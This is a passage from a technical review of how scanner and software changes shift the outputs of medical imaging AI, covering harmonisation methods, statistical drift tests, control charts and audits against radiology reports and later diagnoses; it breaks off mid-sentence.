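A more direct method penalises a network for keeping information about the scanner. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to identify the source of each image from the first network's output, and the first is trained to make the second fail. Luu and Tuchinov applied this to the output of 3DINO. The source collection became only slightly harder to identify (0.95 before, 0.86 after), but accuracy on new collections fell from 0.72 to 0.51. They tested four removal methods on eight sets of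 features, and none of the 32 combinations significantly improved recognition of the sequence.

Their explanation treats the list of numbers that each network produces from an image as a point in space, where the difference between two types of sequence is a direction. These directions differed between collections, so the numbers that identified the collection also carried information about the sequence. Subtracting each collection's average didn't solve the problem because it removes only a shift. ComBat adjusts only location and scale, so it can't correct this difference either.

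The method can work when the training data contain images of the same object from several scanners. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used microscope slides digitised on several scanners and a training penalty to make the output depend less on the scanner. For all five networks tested, variation between scanners fell and the AUC for predicting EGFR status, a genetic marker in tumours, rose. Laboratories can rescan a glass slide repeatedly, which is rarely possible with a patient.

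### Foundation models still encode the scanner

Large pretrained networks still encode information about the scanner. Luu and Tuchinov could identify which collection an image came from using every network they tested, with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.95. In blood-cell microscopy, *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports an accuracy of at least 0.99 for each of 11 networks in identifying which of four scanners had produced an image.

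Information about the site is already in the scans before any pretraining. Rahbar shrank each brain scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels and, without using a neural network, could identify the site with a score of 0.95. Age, sex and diagnosis explained very little of the difference between sites, although unrecorded factors such as head movement may have contributed.

A network can encode information about the scanner without depending on it. 3DINO identified the source collection best and also transferred best to new collections. A hospital therefore learns little about a product's safety from a test that shows only whether its features reveal the scanner. Training on images of the right organ does not guarantee good transfer either. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 networks on 12 outside collections.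 Two mammography networks did best on average, but adapting a network to mammograms did not consistently help, and even the best networks' performance varied between collections.

### Using the metadata to separate anatomy from acquisition

In July 2026, Avci, Borges and colleagues trained a network to recognise how a scan was acquired, so that they could then separate the effects of acquisition from the anatomy (*Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*). They used 169,634 brain MRI volumes from 40,005 patients at two London hospital trusts.

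One method turns each DICOM header into a sentence describing the scanner, sequence and timing. It sorts 21,660 combinations of settings into 1,415 groups, because tiny differences in timing hardly affect the image. The first network learns to give similar codes to images from the same group, even when the images show different patients. The second splits a scan into a map of the anatomy and an acquisition code, then rebuilds the scan with the code of another scanner or sequence.

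Avci and colleagues tested the conversion on ten healthy people scanned at several sites. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the site fell from 0.79 to 0.42, which shows that the conversion reduced scanner information. The average error of a brain-age model barely changed, from 8.80 to 8.89 years, but this is weaker evidence that biological information survived, because the model was already too inaccurate to get much worse.

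They also trained a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on 1,042 people scanned on Siemens machines and tested it on 260 people scanned on GE machines. Balanced accuracy was 0.60 with the original images and 0.65 with the anatomical maps, a difference that could be due to chance. The approach also depends on informative headers. Scans affected by a reconstruction change like the one Soliman found, which left the kernel field the same, could be put in the wrong group.

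### When scanner and disease are linked

The main objection to all these methods is that the type of scanner is often correlated with the diseases of the patients scanned on it. For example, a cancer centre may own the newest machine, so a method that removes everything distinctive about its images may also remove signs of cancer.

In a variation on the ComBat example, suppose scanner B adds 20 points to every reading, illness adds 10, and the spread is the same on both scanners. Only 20% of scanner A's patients are ill, compared with 80% of scanner B's.

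| | Healthy | Ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 40 | 50 | 42 |
| Scanner B | 60 | 70 | 68 |
| Scanner B after matching the averages | 34 | 44 | 42 |

The scanners' averages differ by 26 points, of which 20 come from the scanners and 6 from the difference in disease rates. Matching the averages removes all 26. With equal numbers of patients on each scanner, this shrinks the average gap between ill and healthy people from the true 10 points to 6.4. Without any correction the gap would be 22, because the scanner would be a clue to the diagnosis. A fall in AUC after harmonisation may therefore mean that the method has removed a false clue, a real sign of disease, or both.

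Researchers can include the diagnosis among the characteristics that ComBat preserves. The model then compares the scanners separately for healthy and ill people, and correctly finds a scanner effect of 20. This fails if one scanner has only ill patients and the other only healthy ones, because the scanners then have no group in common. It also can't account for differences that nobody recorded, such as more advanced disease at one hospital.

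Preserving the diagnosis creates another problem when the AI's task is to predict it. In the earlier example, where scanner B also doubled the spread, a reading of 75 became 47.5. That is the result for a healthy patient. For an ill patient, if illness adds 10 points, the formula gives:

(75 − 40 − 10 − 20) / 2 + 40 + 10 = 52.5

The corrected value depends on the diagnosis that the AI is supposed to make, so a hospital can't make this correction for a new patient. A researcher who makes it on test cases leaks the diagnosis into the test data.

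Network features raise the same difficulty. Rahbar removed the information that identified the site from every stage of a network that outlined brain structures. The overlap with the reference outlines (the Dice score, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same amount of information at random lowered it only to 0.83. Retraining the final part of the network might have recovered some of the loss, but much of the information that identified the site clearly also described the anatomy.

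Image conversion networks can add or erase disease. During training, a discriminator gives higher scores to images that look typical of the target scanner. If tumours are more common in that scanner's training images than in the source scanner's, adding a tumour to a converted image can raise its score, and if they are less common, removing one can. *Memory-efficient GAN-based Domain Translation of High Resolution 3D Medical Images* (2020) cites a 2018 paper by Cohen, Luck and Honari on how this kind of training can lead to hallucinated features. Avci and colleagues concede that their method only partly separates disease from acquisition, so it could treat disease as scanner style.

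They tested for this risk in 60 patients with white matter lesions from three centres. Two other converters made automatic lesion outlining substantially worse in several comparisons, while theirs generally maintained or improved it. But they tested a version without the separate anatomical map, so the result doesn't show that the map itself preserves lesions.

Paired reconstructions are the best safeguard when the kernel changes. For a new detector, researchers scan "travelling subjects", people who visit several scanners. These groups are small. *CATNUS* describes one dataset of a single healthy man scanned on 116 machines and another of five healthy adults, each scanned on four. Such data can show that a method preserves healthy anatomy, but not that it preserves a small tumour.

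### Why a better AUC can leave the threshold wrong

Harmonisation can restore a model's ranking of patients without returning its scores to the scale on which the developer set the threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, random error lowered the AUC from 0.921 to 0.841 and raised the recall rate from 5.5% to 12.6%. Suppose a conversion removes all the random error but leaves every score 0.5 too high. The AUC returns to 0.921, but the recall rate is 13.2%, slightly worse than before the conversion.

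The choice of reference can have the same effect. If ComBat moves scanners A and B from averages of 40 and 60 to a common average of 50, their measurements become comparable. But if the model's threshold of 50 was set on scanner A, half of all patients will now exceed it. *Consensus in the Parliament of AI* (2025) used its largest centre as the reference. For a model already in use, the better reference is the equipment on which its threshold was set.

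Conversion can also overcorrect. Before Krishnan and colleagues converted the lung scans, GE's STANDARD kernel gave emphysema percentages 3.7 points lower than the soft Siemens kernel, after adjusting for age, sex and smoking. After conversion, they were 3.3 points higher, even though repeated measurements of the same person had become more consistent across the whole collection. For someone with 3% emphysema on the Siemens scale, a converted GE scan would typically give about 6%, which is above a 5% cut-off. A hospital that harmonises its images therefore still has to count how many patients cross the existing threshold, and may need to correct the scores or reset the threshold.

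## Can drift be detected from images and scores alone?

A hospital can correct a model after a scanner change only if someone notices the change. Diagnoses may take years to arrive, so researchers have developed monitoring methods that use file headers, images and the model's scores instead. In each case, staff compare recent examinations with the reference set used to validate the model.

### Reading the file headers

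The simplest check is a program that reads the manufacturer, model, software version and protocol from each DICOM header and reports any combination the hospital has not tested. It needs no statistics, because a single new version number is enough to trigger a report. In Aberdeen, it would have revealed the upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8 with the first examination on each machine.

The identical kernel labels that Soliman found show that headers do not reveal every change. Headers also cannot show that a disease has become more common.

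### Comparing two sets of scores

The simplest check on the scores is to count flags, which would reveal either shift in the earlier mammography example within a few weeks. But a flag count uses only one point on the scale. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test compares the whole distribution of scores. For every score x, it takes the share of examinations at or below x in the reference set, F_ref(x), and in the new examinations, F_new(x), and finds the largest gap:

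D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

In the mammography example, about 60% of healthy women's original scores are at or below 0.25. After every score rises by 0.5, only 40% are at or below 0.25, so D is about 0.20.

Some gap will appear by chance even if nothing has changed. With n reference examinations and m new ones, chance produces a gap above the following limit in roughly a share α of tests:

limit = √(−ln(α/2) / 2) × √(1/n + 1/m)

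At α = 0.05, with 1,000 reference examinations and 250 new ones, the limit is 0.096, so the test would almost certainly detect the shift. With only 10 new examinations, the limit rises to 0.43 and the test would usually miss the shift.

Some models give several scores per image, such as one for each of four categories of breast density. Each score needs its own test, and four tests at the 5% level could raise false alarms in up to 20% of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the four is run at the 1.25% level.

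### Comparing two sets of images

An image contains far too many pixels to compare one by one, so a neural network called an encoder first summarises each image as a list of numbers, its features. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures how far apart two groups of images are. It starts with the similarity κ between two images with features a and b, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart:

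κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ)

Here σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and researchers often use the median distance between all the images. The test compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between groups, leaving out comparisons of an image with itself:

MMD² = mean κ(old, old) + mean κ(new, new) − 2 × mean κ(old, new)

Suppose each image has just one feature. Two old images have the values 0 and 1, two new ones have 3 and 4, and σ is 1. The similarity within each pair is 0.607, and the average similarity between an old image and a new one is 0.039, so MMD² is 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.079, or about 1.13.

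A permutation test checks whether 1.13 is unusual by shuffling the labels "old" and "new" and recalculating MMD². Four images can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two groupings give −0.65 and −0.48. The real grouping has the largest value, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so four images can never prove a change. With four images in each group, there are 35 possible groupings, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or 0.03.

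With larger groups, the computer tries a random sample of shuffles. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used 200 old and 200 new chest X-rays and 999 shuffles. If b shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, then:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999)

If 12 shuffles did so, p would be 0.013. A mammography examination usually has four images, which resemble each other because they show the same woman. The shuffle must therefore keep each examination's images together, or the test will raise too many false alarms.

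### Which test detects which change

Roschewitz and colleagues compared the two tests in their work on identifying shifts, which they first posted in November 2024 and presented at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, in September 2025. They repeatedly drew samples from public collections while changing the mix of scanners, the share of women or the share of patients with disease. For 1,000 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection, they report these detection rates:

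| What changed | Score test (K-S) | Feature test (MMD) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with pneumonia | 100% | 65% |
| Share of women | 5% | 100% |
| Mix of two scanners | 75% | 100% |

The gap between the score test and the feature tests was wider in mammography. With 250 examinations from an American collection that covered six scanners, the score test detected 25% of the acquisition shifts. The feature tests detected at least 80%, except when the encoder had random weights. The best encoders were trained on unlabelled images. One trained only on everyday photographs did as well as or better than one trained on mammograms, so a hospital could use a freely available encoder.

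Roschewitz and colleagues recommend running both tests and correcting for the total number of tests. With 1,000 images, this combination detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended, but somewhat more often in mammography.

The 25% figure does not necessarily mean that the score test failed. The mammography model graded breast density rather than detecting cancer. If a new mix of scanners barely changed its grades, the score test had little to detect. Each scanner also imaged different women, so the feature tests may have responded partly to differences in anatomy.

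Results from eye screening are less favourable to the MMD. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 photographs of the retina to compare the K-S test with a version of the MMD that learns its own measure of similarity and with a network trained to tell old images from new. If the network succeeds on images it has not seen, the two groups must differ. The network did best overall, and the MMD was the weakest at detecting a change in image quality.

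The number of images needed depended heavily on the change. All three methods detected a switch to unusably poor photographs with 100 training images and at most 200 test images from each group. The network needed 30,000 training images to detect a change in the share of men and women, and still missed a fifth of cases. A small clinic might take years to collect that many images. Training a new network for every comparison also takes a lot of computation, so Roschewitz and colleagues left this method out.

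### Identifying the kind of shift

An alarm does not tell a hospital which kind of shift has occurred, and so which remedy to use. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore added a procedure that starts when either test raises an alarm:

1. Estimate how common the disease is among the new patients, using the model's scores.
2. Resample the reference set so that the disease is equally common there.
3. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ significantly, prevalence explains the alarm.
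4. If they still differ, the images have changed. Compare the scores again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well. Otherwise, only the images have changed.

The first step looks for the ratio w between the new and old share of each diagnosis. Let p_i be the probability that the model gives to diagnosis i. The procedure chooses the ratios that come closest to satisfying this equation for every diagnosis:

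old share of i = mean over new images of [p_i / (w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + …)]

This works if the model's probabilities were right on the reference set and if ill and healthy people still look the same on the images. An acquisition shift breaks the second condition. A simpler estimate based on the flag rate shows how large the error can be. In the Swiss screening programme, the AI flagged 84% of women with cancer and 18% of the others. Suppose sharper images raised the overall flag rate from 18.6% to 25%. Anyone who assumed that only prevalence had changed would calculate:

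(0.25 − 0.18) / (0.84 − 0.18) = 0.11

The estimated cancer rate would be 11%, when the true rate was 0.6%. The features would probably still differ after resampling, so the four-step procedure would correctly report a change in the images. But a reference set with so many added cancers might have scores like the new ones, in which case the procedure would also wrongly report a change in prevalence.

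In tests with 1,000 images, the procedure correctly identified pure prevalence shifts 95% of the time. For acquisition shifts, it was correct 89% of the time on average with 500 images or 250 mammography examinations. It was less accurate when scanners and prevalence changed together, at 79% in mammography and 77% on the Spanish chest X-rays, even with 1,000 images.

A conference reviewer objected that without diagnoses, nobody can tell whether prevalence has really changed or the model works badly on new data. Roschewitz and colleagues answered this objection only for the kinds of shift they created in their tests. The procedure also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, because both change the images. Staff would have to check the image headers and the patients' ages and sexes to tell them apart.

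### Chest X-rays in the first wave of COVID-19

Most of these experiments create the shift artificially, but the COVID-19 pandemic caused a real one. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group near Toronto. From March 2020, signs of COVID-19 pneumonia became common on the images, and fewer patients came with other diseases.

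The classifier's average AUC across 14 findings hardly changed during the first COVID-19 wave. A test that combined image features with the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, both with a delay. It compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the two periods. The changes were obvious to radiologists, so the hospital would have learned nothing new from the alarm.

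Kore and colleagues also artificially changed the mix of patients. With 500 images in each group, the combined test never detected an increase in the share of men. With 4,000, it detected the increase once men made up an extra 40% of the sample. The test detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only once they made up an extra 30%. A monitor could therefore be slower to detect a change that affects older people.

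The pandemic changed the patients rather than the scanners, so it is weak evidence of how fast a hospital would detect a software update. The classifier may also have got worse despite its stable AUC, because the AUC averages 14 findings, doesn't depend on the decision threshold, and relies on diagnoses that software extracted from the radiologists' reports.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

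Another approach is to estimate the harm directly. If a model flags 100 X-rays with an average stated probability of 80%, and its probabilities are right, about 80 of those patients have the disease. Adding up the probabilities of the unflagged patients gives the expected number of missed cases. These counts can then be used to estimate sensitivity, specificity and the share of flagged people who are ill, without knowing any patient's diagnosis.

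Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, compared this method with two others that first learn how confidence relates to accuracy on validation cases. Difference of confidences subtracts any fall in average confidence from the known accuracy:

estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (mean validation confidence − mean new confidence)

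If a model was 90% accurate on the validation cases and its average confidence then drops from 95% to 88% on new cases, one method subtracts the seven-point drop and estimates the new accuracy at 83%. Average threshold confidence instead sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of validation cases above it matches the validation accuracy, here 90%. The share of new cases above the same cut-off is the estimate. Flühmann and colleagues extended both methods by treating flagged and unflagged cases separately.

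Flühmann and colleagues tested the methods on three large collections of chest X-rays. The estimates of accuracy were off by less than one percentage point on average for new images from the collection a model had learned from, and by about five points for the other collections. Taking the models' probabilities at face value gave very poor estimates of the share of flagged patients who were ill, which they attribute to poor model calibration. When they changed only the prevalence, all the methods gave inaccurate estimates.

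Calibration drift makes these estimates less reliable because they are calculated from the probabilities that have drifted. In the example of 10,000 women, the probabilities were correct before the shift. The table compares the true values with the simplest method's estimates.

| | Original scores | All 0.5 higher | All 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, true | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Cancers missed, estimated | 29 | 42 | 17 |
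| Flagged women with cancer, true | 9% | 5% | 18% |
| Flagged women with cancer, estimated | 9% | 11% | 9% |

After the downward shift, the model misses 16 more cancers, but the estimated number of misses falls by 12. The two methods that learn from validation cases can correct a constant error in the model's confidence, but they too assume this error stays the same on new images.

According to *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023), a model's confidence mainly reflects how much the diagnoses overlap in appearance, so it does not reliably fall on images unlike those the model was trained on. Newer methods may do better, but the one in Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, is for tabular data, not images.

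### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

Badea and colleagues designed an experiment to separate a change in the images from a change in the model's answers. The last layer of their chest X-ray networks computes each answer as a weighted sum of 1,024 features, so some changes in the features cancel out. If an answer were 2a − b, for example, raising a by 1 and b by 2 would leave it unchanged. When they altered the features in this way, every answer stayed the same, but the feature test raised an alarm in all six trials, while the score test raised none.

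Badea and colleagues also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as adding blur, noise or brightness. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score test in 52%. Neither rate measures harm, so they checked which signal best predicted it. The change in the average stated probability best predicted a worse Brier score, with a typical error about half that of a simple average. A feature test best predicted a loss of AUC. Both networks ranked these X-rays only moderately well (AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71), and the alterations were digital, so the best predictors could differ for real scanners.

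A feature test can also miss a change that matters. In two further networks, Badea and colleagues raised all the outputs by a fixed amount. The score test detected the four larger of the six increases, and the feature test detected none.

The score test can also miss harm when a disease is rare. Suppose new processing software smoothed away the signs of cancer, so that the 80 women with cancer in the example got the same distribution of scores as healthy women. Sensitivity would fall from 64% to 5%, and the AUC to 0.5. But the flag rate would only fall from 5.5% to 5.0%, and the largest gap between the old and new score distributions would be about 0.005. The K-S test would need more than 120,000 examinations in each group to detect a gap that small reliably. A feature test might detect the smoothing, but only diagnoses, or radiologists' reports as a substitute, could show that it had removed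 the signs of cancer.

An alarm triggered by a change in the images is therefore a reason to look for a cause, starting with the image headers, recent service visits and the routing of images. By itself, it does not justify switching the AI off or moving its threshold. If the scores have also changed, the case for acting is stronger, and radiologists can review the affected examinations while they wait for diagnoses.

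*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a rare example of drift monitoring in practice, though not from imaging. Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, monitored the inputs of a model that predicts hospital admissions, and in mid-2023 it detected a shift in the results of one blood test. Clalit then ran the model with and without a correction for the shift to see how much the predictions changed.

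### False alarms and the length of the window

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in about one of every 20 comparisons where nothing has changed. A hospital that runs three tests a week on each of five scanners should therefore expect about 39 false alarms a year. Dividing the 5% threshold by the 15 weekly tests reduces this to at most two or three a year, but a real change must then be larger for the test to detect it.

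Some drift measures are almost useless with small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing changed. The population stability index, a measure common in banking, compares the shares of cases in ten groups, and a value above 0.2 usually triggers an alarm. With 50 cases a day, there were false alarms on all 30 days, but with 200 cases a day, there were false alarms on fewer than two. This happens because with ten groups and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18.

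The K-S test raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30 at every sample size, and it detected the larger shifts well. The MMD raised equally few false alarms but detected almost none of the gradual changes that Singh made to one variable. Few false alarms can therefore mean that a test is not sensitive enough. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without it.

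The hospital must also choose how many days of examinations to compare at a time. A long window contains more cases but dilutes a recent change. If new software raised every score a week ago, only a quarter of the examinations in a four-week window are affected, and the gap of 0.20 in the K-S test shrinks to 0.05. A short window is better for detecting large, sudden changes, and a long one is better for small, lasting changes. When an upgrade is planned, staff know the date and can directly compare examinations from before and after it.

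### Monitoring each scanner separately

Pooling data from all scanners gives larger samples but can hide a change in one of them. Suppose five mammography machines each have a flag rate of 11%, and an upgrade raises one machine's rate to 30%. The overall rate rises to only about 15%.

In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice with a model that uses breast MRI to predict whether chemotherapy will eliminate a tumour. They inserted artificial scores into the results from four sites and tested for drift with the K-S test.

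| What the test compared | Drift detected | Stable periods without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All sites together, with a shared reference | 55% | 93% |
| Each site, with a shared reference | 90% | 65% |
| Each site, with its own reference | 86% | 86% |
| Each site, with its own first live results | 66% | 80% |
| Each site, with a reference that adapts to it | 82% | 79% |

A shared reference caused many false alarms because a site whose scores have always differed looks as if it has drifted. Using each site's own reference gave the best balance, although two sites had only 11 and 14 reference patients. The results are averages over many simulations with artificial drift, so the ranking matters more than the exact figures. In a hospital, each combination of scanner, software version and protocol should be treated as a separate site.

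A new scanner has no past data to use as a reference. Its first weeks are a convenient baseline, but any problem present from the start may become part of that baseline. If the AI flagged half the women from the first day, as it did in Aberdeen, a monitor trained on those weeks would not detect the problem.

### Detecting gradual change

A reference that is regularly updated can also hide slow drift. If the average score rises by 0.02 standard deviations a month, a comparison with the previous month will almost never detect it. After two years, however, the total rise is 0.48 standard deviations, nearly as large as the shift that more than doubled the recall rate in the earlier example. The adaptive reference of Rafael-Palou and colleagues blends in recent results only when the test raises no alarm, which keeps out sudden changes but not slow ones. A hospital therefore needs at least one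 comparison with the original, fixed reference.

Control charts, which factories use to monitor production, suit this task. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, most of them scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, applied two kinds to medical images. A three-sigma chart raises an alarm when a day's value is more than three standard deviations (σ) from the normal mean μ. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up smaller deviations from day to day. For an increase, the running total S after day i is:

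S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ − k)

Here x_i is the day's value, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often σ/2. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, commonly 4σ. A second total tracks decreases in the same way. If the daily value rises by one standard deviation and stays there, S grows by about σ/2 a day and crosses the limit on about the ninth day. A three-sigma chart would take about 44 days on average, because only one day in 44 would exceed its limit.

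The CUSUM chart also raises more false alarms. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, it raises one about every 168 days with these settings, compared with every 370 for the three-sigma chart. In simulations by Zamzmi and colleagues, CUSUM detected a change from adult to children's chest X-rays within a day and wrongly oriented CT images within a few days. These changes are much more obvious than a new reconstruction kernel, so how quickly such a chart would detect the effects of a real software update remains unknown.

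## What can radiology reports, audits and later diagnoses reveal?

Tests on images and scores can show that something has changed. To find out whether the AI has become less accurate, a hospital must compare the AI's results with the patients' actual condition. Better evidence of that condition usually takes longer to arrive. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends using pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible, and accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as a substitute.

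| Evidence | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the radiologist | Days | Both can miss the same disease |
| Labels that software extracts from reports | Days to weeks | Adds the software's own reading errors |
| Expert review of a sample | Weeks | Covers few cases |
| Biopsy or follow-up | Weeks to years | Some patients never have further tests |

### Agreement with the radiologist

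*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that manually comparing the AI's results with radiology reports is fairly common because it is simple. Ten participants did not monitor their AI at all, since many of their projects were still at an early stage.

The overall agreement rate can be misleading when a disease is rare. If 3% of head scans show bleeding and the AI stops flagging anything, its results will still match 97% of the reports. A hospital should calculate agreement separately for reports that identify the disease and reports that do not.

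Some hospitals ask clinicians to rate the AI's results instead. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, collected 638 ratings over 13 weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, and 78.1% were positive. In 41 of the 140 negative ratings, clinicians reported that the AI had missed something clinically relevant. Such complaints help find errors, but the ratings covered only 14.9% of the AI's reports. Clinicians also look more often at cases that the AI has flagged or that they disagree with, so the share of positive ratings does not measure accuracy.

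Agreement also becomes weaker evidence once radiologists can see the AI's result before writing their reports. If they start to defer to it, agreement will rise even if the AI gets no better. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a trial of monitoring software for chest X-ray AI at two NHS trusts. Over three months, agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers suggest the rise may reflect growing reliance on automation, though an easier mix of cases could have the same effect. A hospital can test for deference by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without the AI's result.

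### Labels extracted from reports

Large hospitals produce too many reports to compare by hand. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) monitored Aidoc, a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain, by using a language model to extract findings from reports. They studied 332,809 head CT scans from 37 American radiology practices. Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of the scans. Reading all 332,809 reports at one minute each would have taken one person nearly three years of full-time work.

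Language models make mistakes, and *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) warns that these can distort the measured performance of the AI under test. Suppose 300 of 10,000 head scans show bleeding. The AI flags 90% of those 300 and 5% of the other 9,700. The language model labels every scan correctly except for 1% of the healthy ones, or 97 scans, which it marks as showing bleeding. The AI flags only about five of these 97, so its sensitivity appears to be:

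(270 + 5) / (300 + 97) = 69%

If 30% of the scans showed bleeding, the same error rate would lower the apparent sensitivity only from 90% to 88%. So a language model that is 99% accurate on healthy patients can still be too inaccurate for monitoring a rare disease.

A constant labelling error matters less if the hospital only wants to detect a change. But a new language model, a reworded prompt or a new report template could alter the labels, and this could be mistaken for drift in the imaging AI. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) recommends monitoring the language models too. In that study, a group of open-source models did at least as well as a version of GPT-4o at using reports to assess a brain-bleed detector. Ambiguous wording such as "possible small haemorrhage" remains difficult to label because it is neither a yes nor a no.

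Even perfect extraction from a report recovers only what the radiologist wrote. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) points out that reports are clinical documents, not complete lists of what is visible in the image. A radiologist may leave out an old, harmless finding. If the AI correctly flags it, a comparison with the report will count the flag as a false alarm.

### The Assess-AI registry

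The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a national registry that compares AI results with reports in this way, and described its design in a 2026 journal article. The registry covers 12 uses of AI, including detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and spinal fractures, and assessing breast density. It does not cover breast cancer detection, for which a same-day report would be a poor substitute for follow-up.

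Each hospital sends the registry the AI's result, the text of the report, the patient's demographic details and information about the scan, after removing all identifying information except the date. In an example from the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the registry's software combines the report with a question about whether the radiologist reports bleeding in the skull, and a language model outputs "positive" or "negative". The college calls this output "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it.

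The registry then calculates how often the AI and the report agree, and compares the hospital with others that use AI for the same purpose. When the AI and the report disagree, hospital staff can open the images, the report and the AI's result together to find out why. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a scanner software upgrade that lowers agreement. Staff could trace the fall to the upgrade by filtering the results by scanner and software version.

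This makes the registry well suited to detecting the effects of scanner changes, especially if several hospitals install the same upgrade on different dates. It is less suited to measuring accuracy, since a hospital's radiologists could agree with the AI unusually often because they rely heavily on it.

### A routine audit for collapsed lungs

The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit of AI for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that a hospital can run with or without language software. In the simple version, staff collect every chest X-ray that the AI flagged over a set period and check each image and report to find the share of flags that were correct. They also check whether emergency doctors had recognised the collapsed lung before the report arrived. Because staff look only at flagged X-rays, this version cannot measure how many cases the AI missed.

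In the fuller version, software searches all the reports for mentions of pneumothorax, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax". When a report and the AI disagree, an expert radiologist decides which is right, as in silent testing. The hospital can then calculate sensitivity and specificity. It repeats the audit after clinicians start to use the AI's results. To look for drift, the hospital can skip the expert review as long as it uses the same method every time.

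The college gives a hypothetical example in which disagreement rises from 3% to 8% between two audits. It suggests that this could prompt staff to review the affected cases and monitor more closely until they know the cause. The importance of such a rise depends on the size of the audits. With 100 X-rays in each, disagreements would rise from three to eight, which could easily be chance. With 300, they would rise from nine to 24, which would be hard to explain by chance. A hospital that expects a scanner upgrade should run one audit just before it and another just after.

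Experts should still check some of the cases that both the AI and the radiologist passed as clear. Suppose the AI correctly flags 200 collapsed lungs in 10,000 X-rays, and experts review a random 5% of the 9,700 X-rays it did not flag. If they find one collapsed lung, the best estimate is that the AI missed 20, for a sensitivity of 91%. But with only one case found, the true number missed could be anywhere from 1 to about 110, and the sensitivity could be as low as 64%. Experts will learn more by reviewing every X-ray that the AI did not flag but whose report mentions a collapsed lung, plus a random sample of those that both the AI and the radiologist passed as clear.

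### Diseases that nobody looked for

Biopsy gives the most reliable diagnosis, but doctors usually order one only if the AI or a radiologist finds something suspicious. This can cause verification bias, the error that results when people who get a definitive test differ from those who don't. In a hypothetical example, 100 women have cancer, and a change in image processing makes cancers harder for both the AI and the radiologist to detect.

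| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds | 80 | 60 |
| Radiologist finds | 85 | 65 |
| Both find | 75 | 57 |
| At least one finds | 90 | 68 |
| AI's share of the cancers found | 89% | 88% |

The AI's true sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, but its apparent sensitivity hardly changes because the missed cancers are left out of the calculation. The hospital would be more likely to notice the problem if it also tracked the number of cancers it found per 1,000 women, which would fall by about a quarter.

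Longer follow-up finds many of the missing cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's AI had a sensitivity of 91% for cancers found at the original screening, but 54% for all 2,001 cancers diagnosed within 39 months. Of these, 1,125 were found only after the original screening. The AI had flagged roughly a quarter of those later cancers, about 280, and a comparison with the original reports would have counted those flags as false alarms.

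Some of the cancers were probably too small to see or had not yet developed, so the lower figure does not mean that the AI overlooked nearly half of the visible ones.

### How many cancers a comparison needs

Suppose a screening programme knows that its AI has a sensitivity of 90% and wants to detect a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting changes in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a change from a known rate p₀ to a new rate p₁, the number of cases it needs is approximately:

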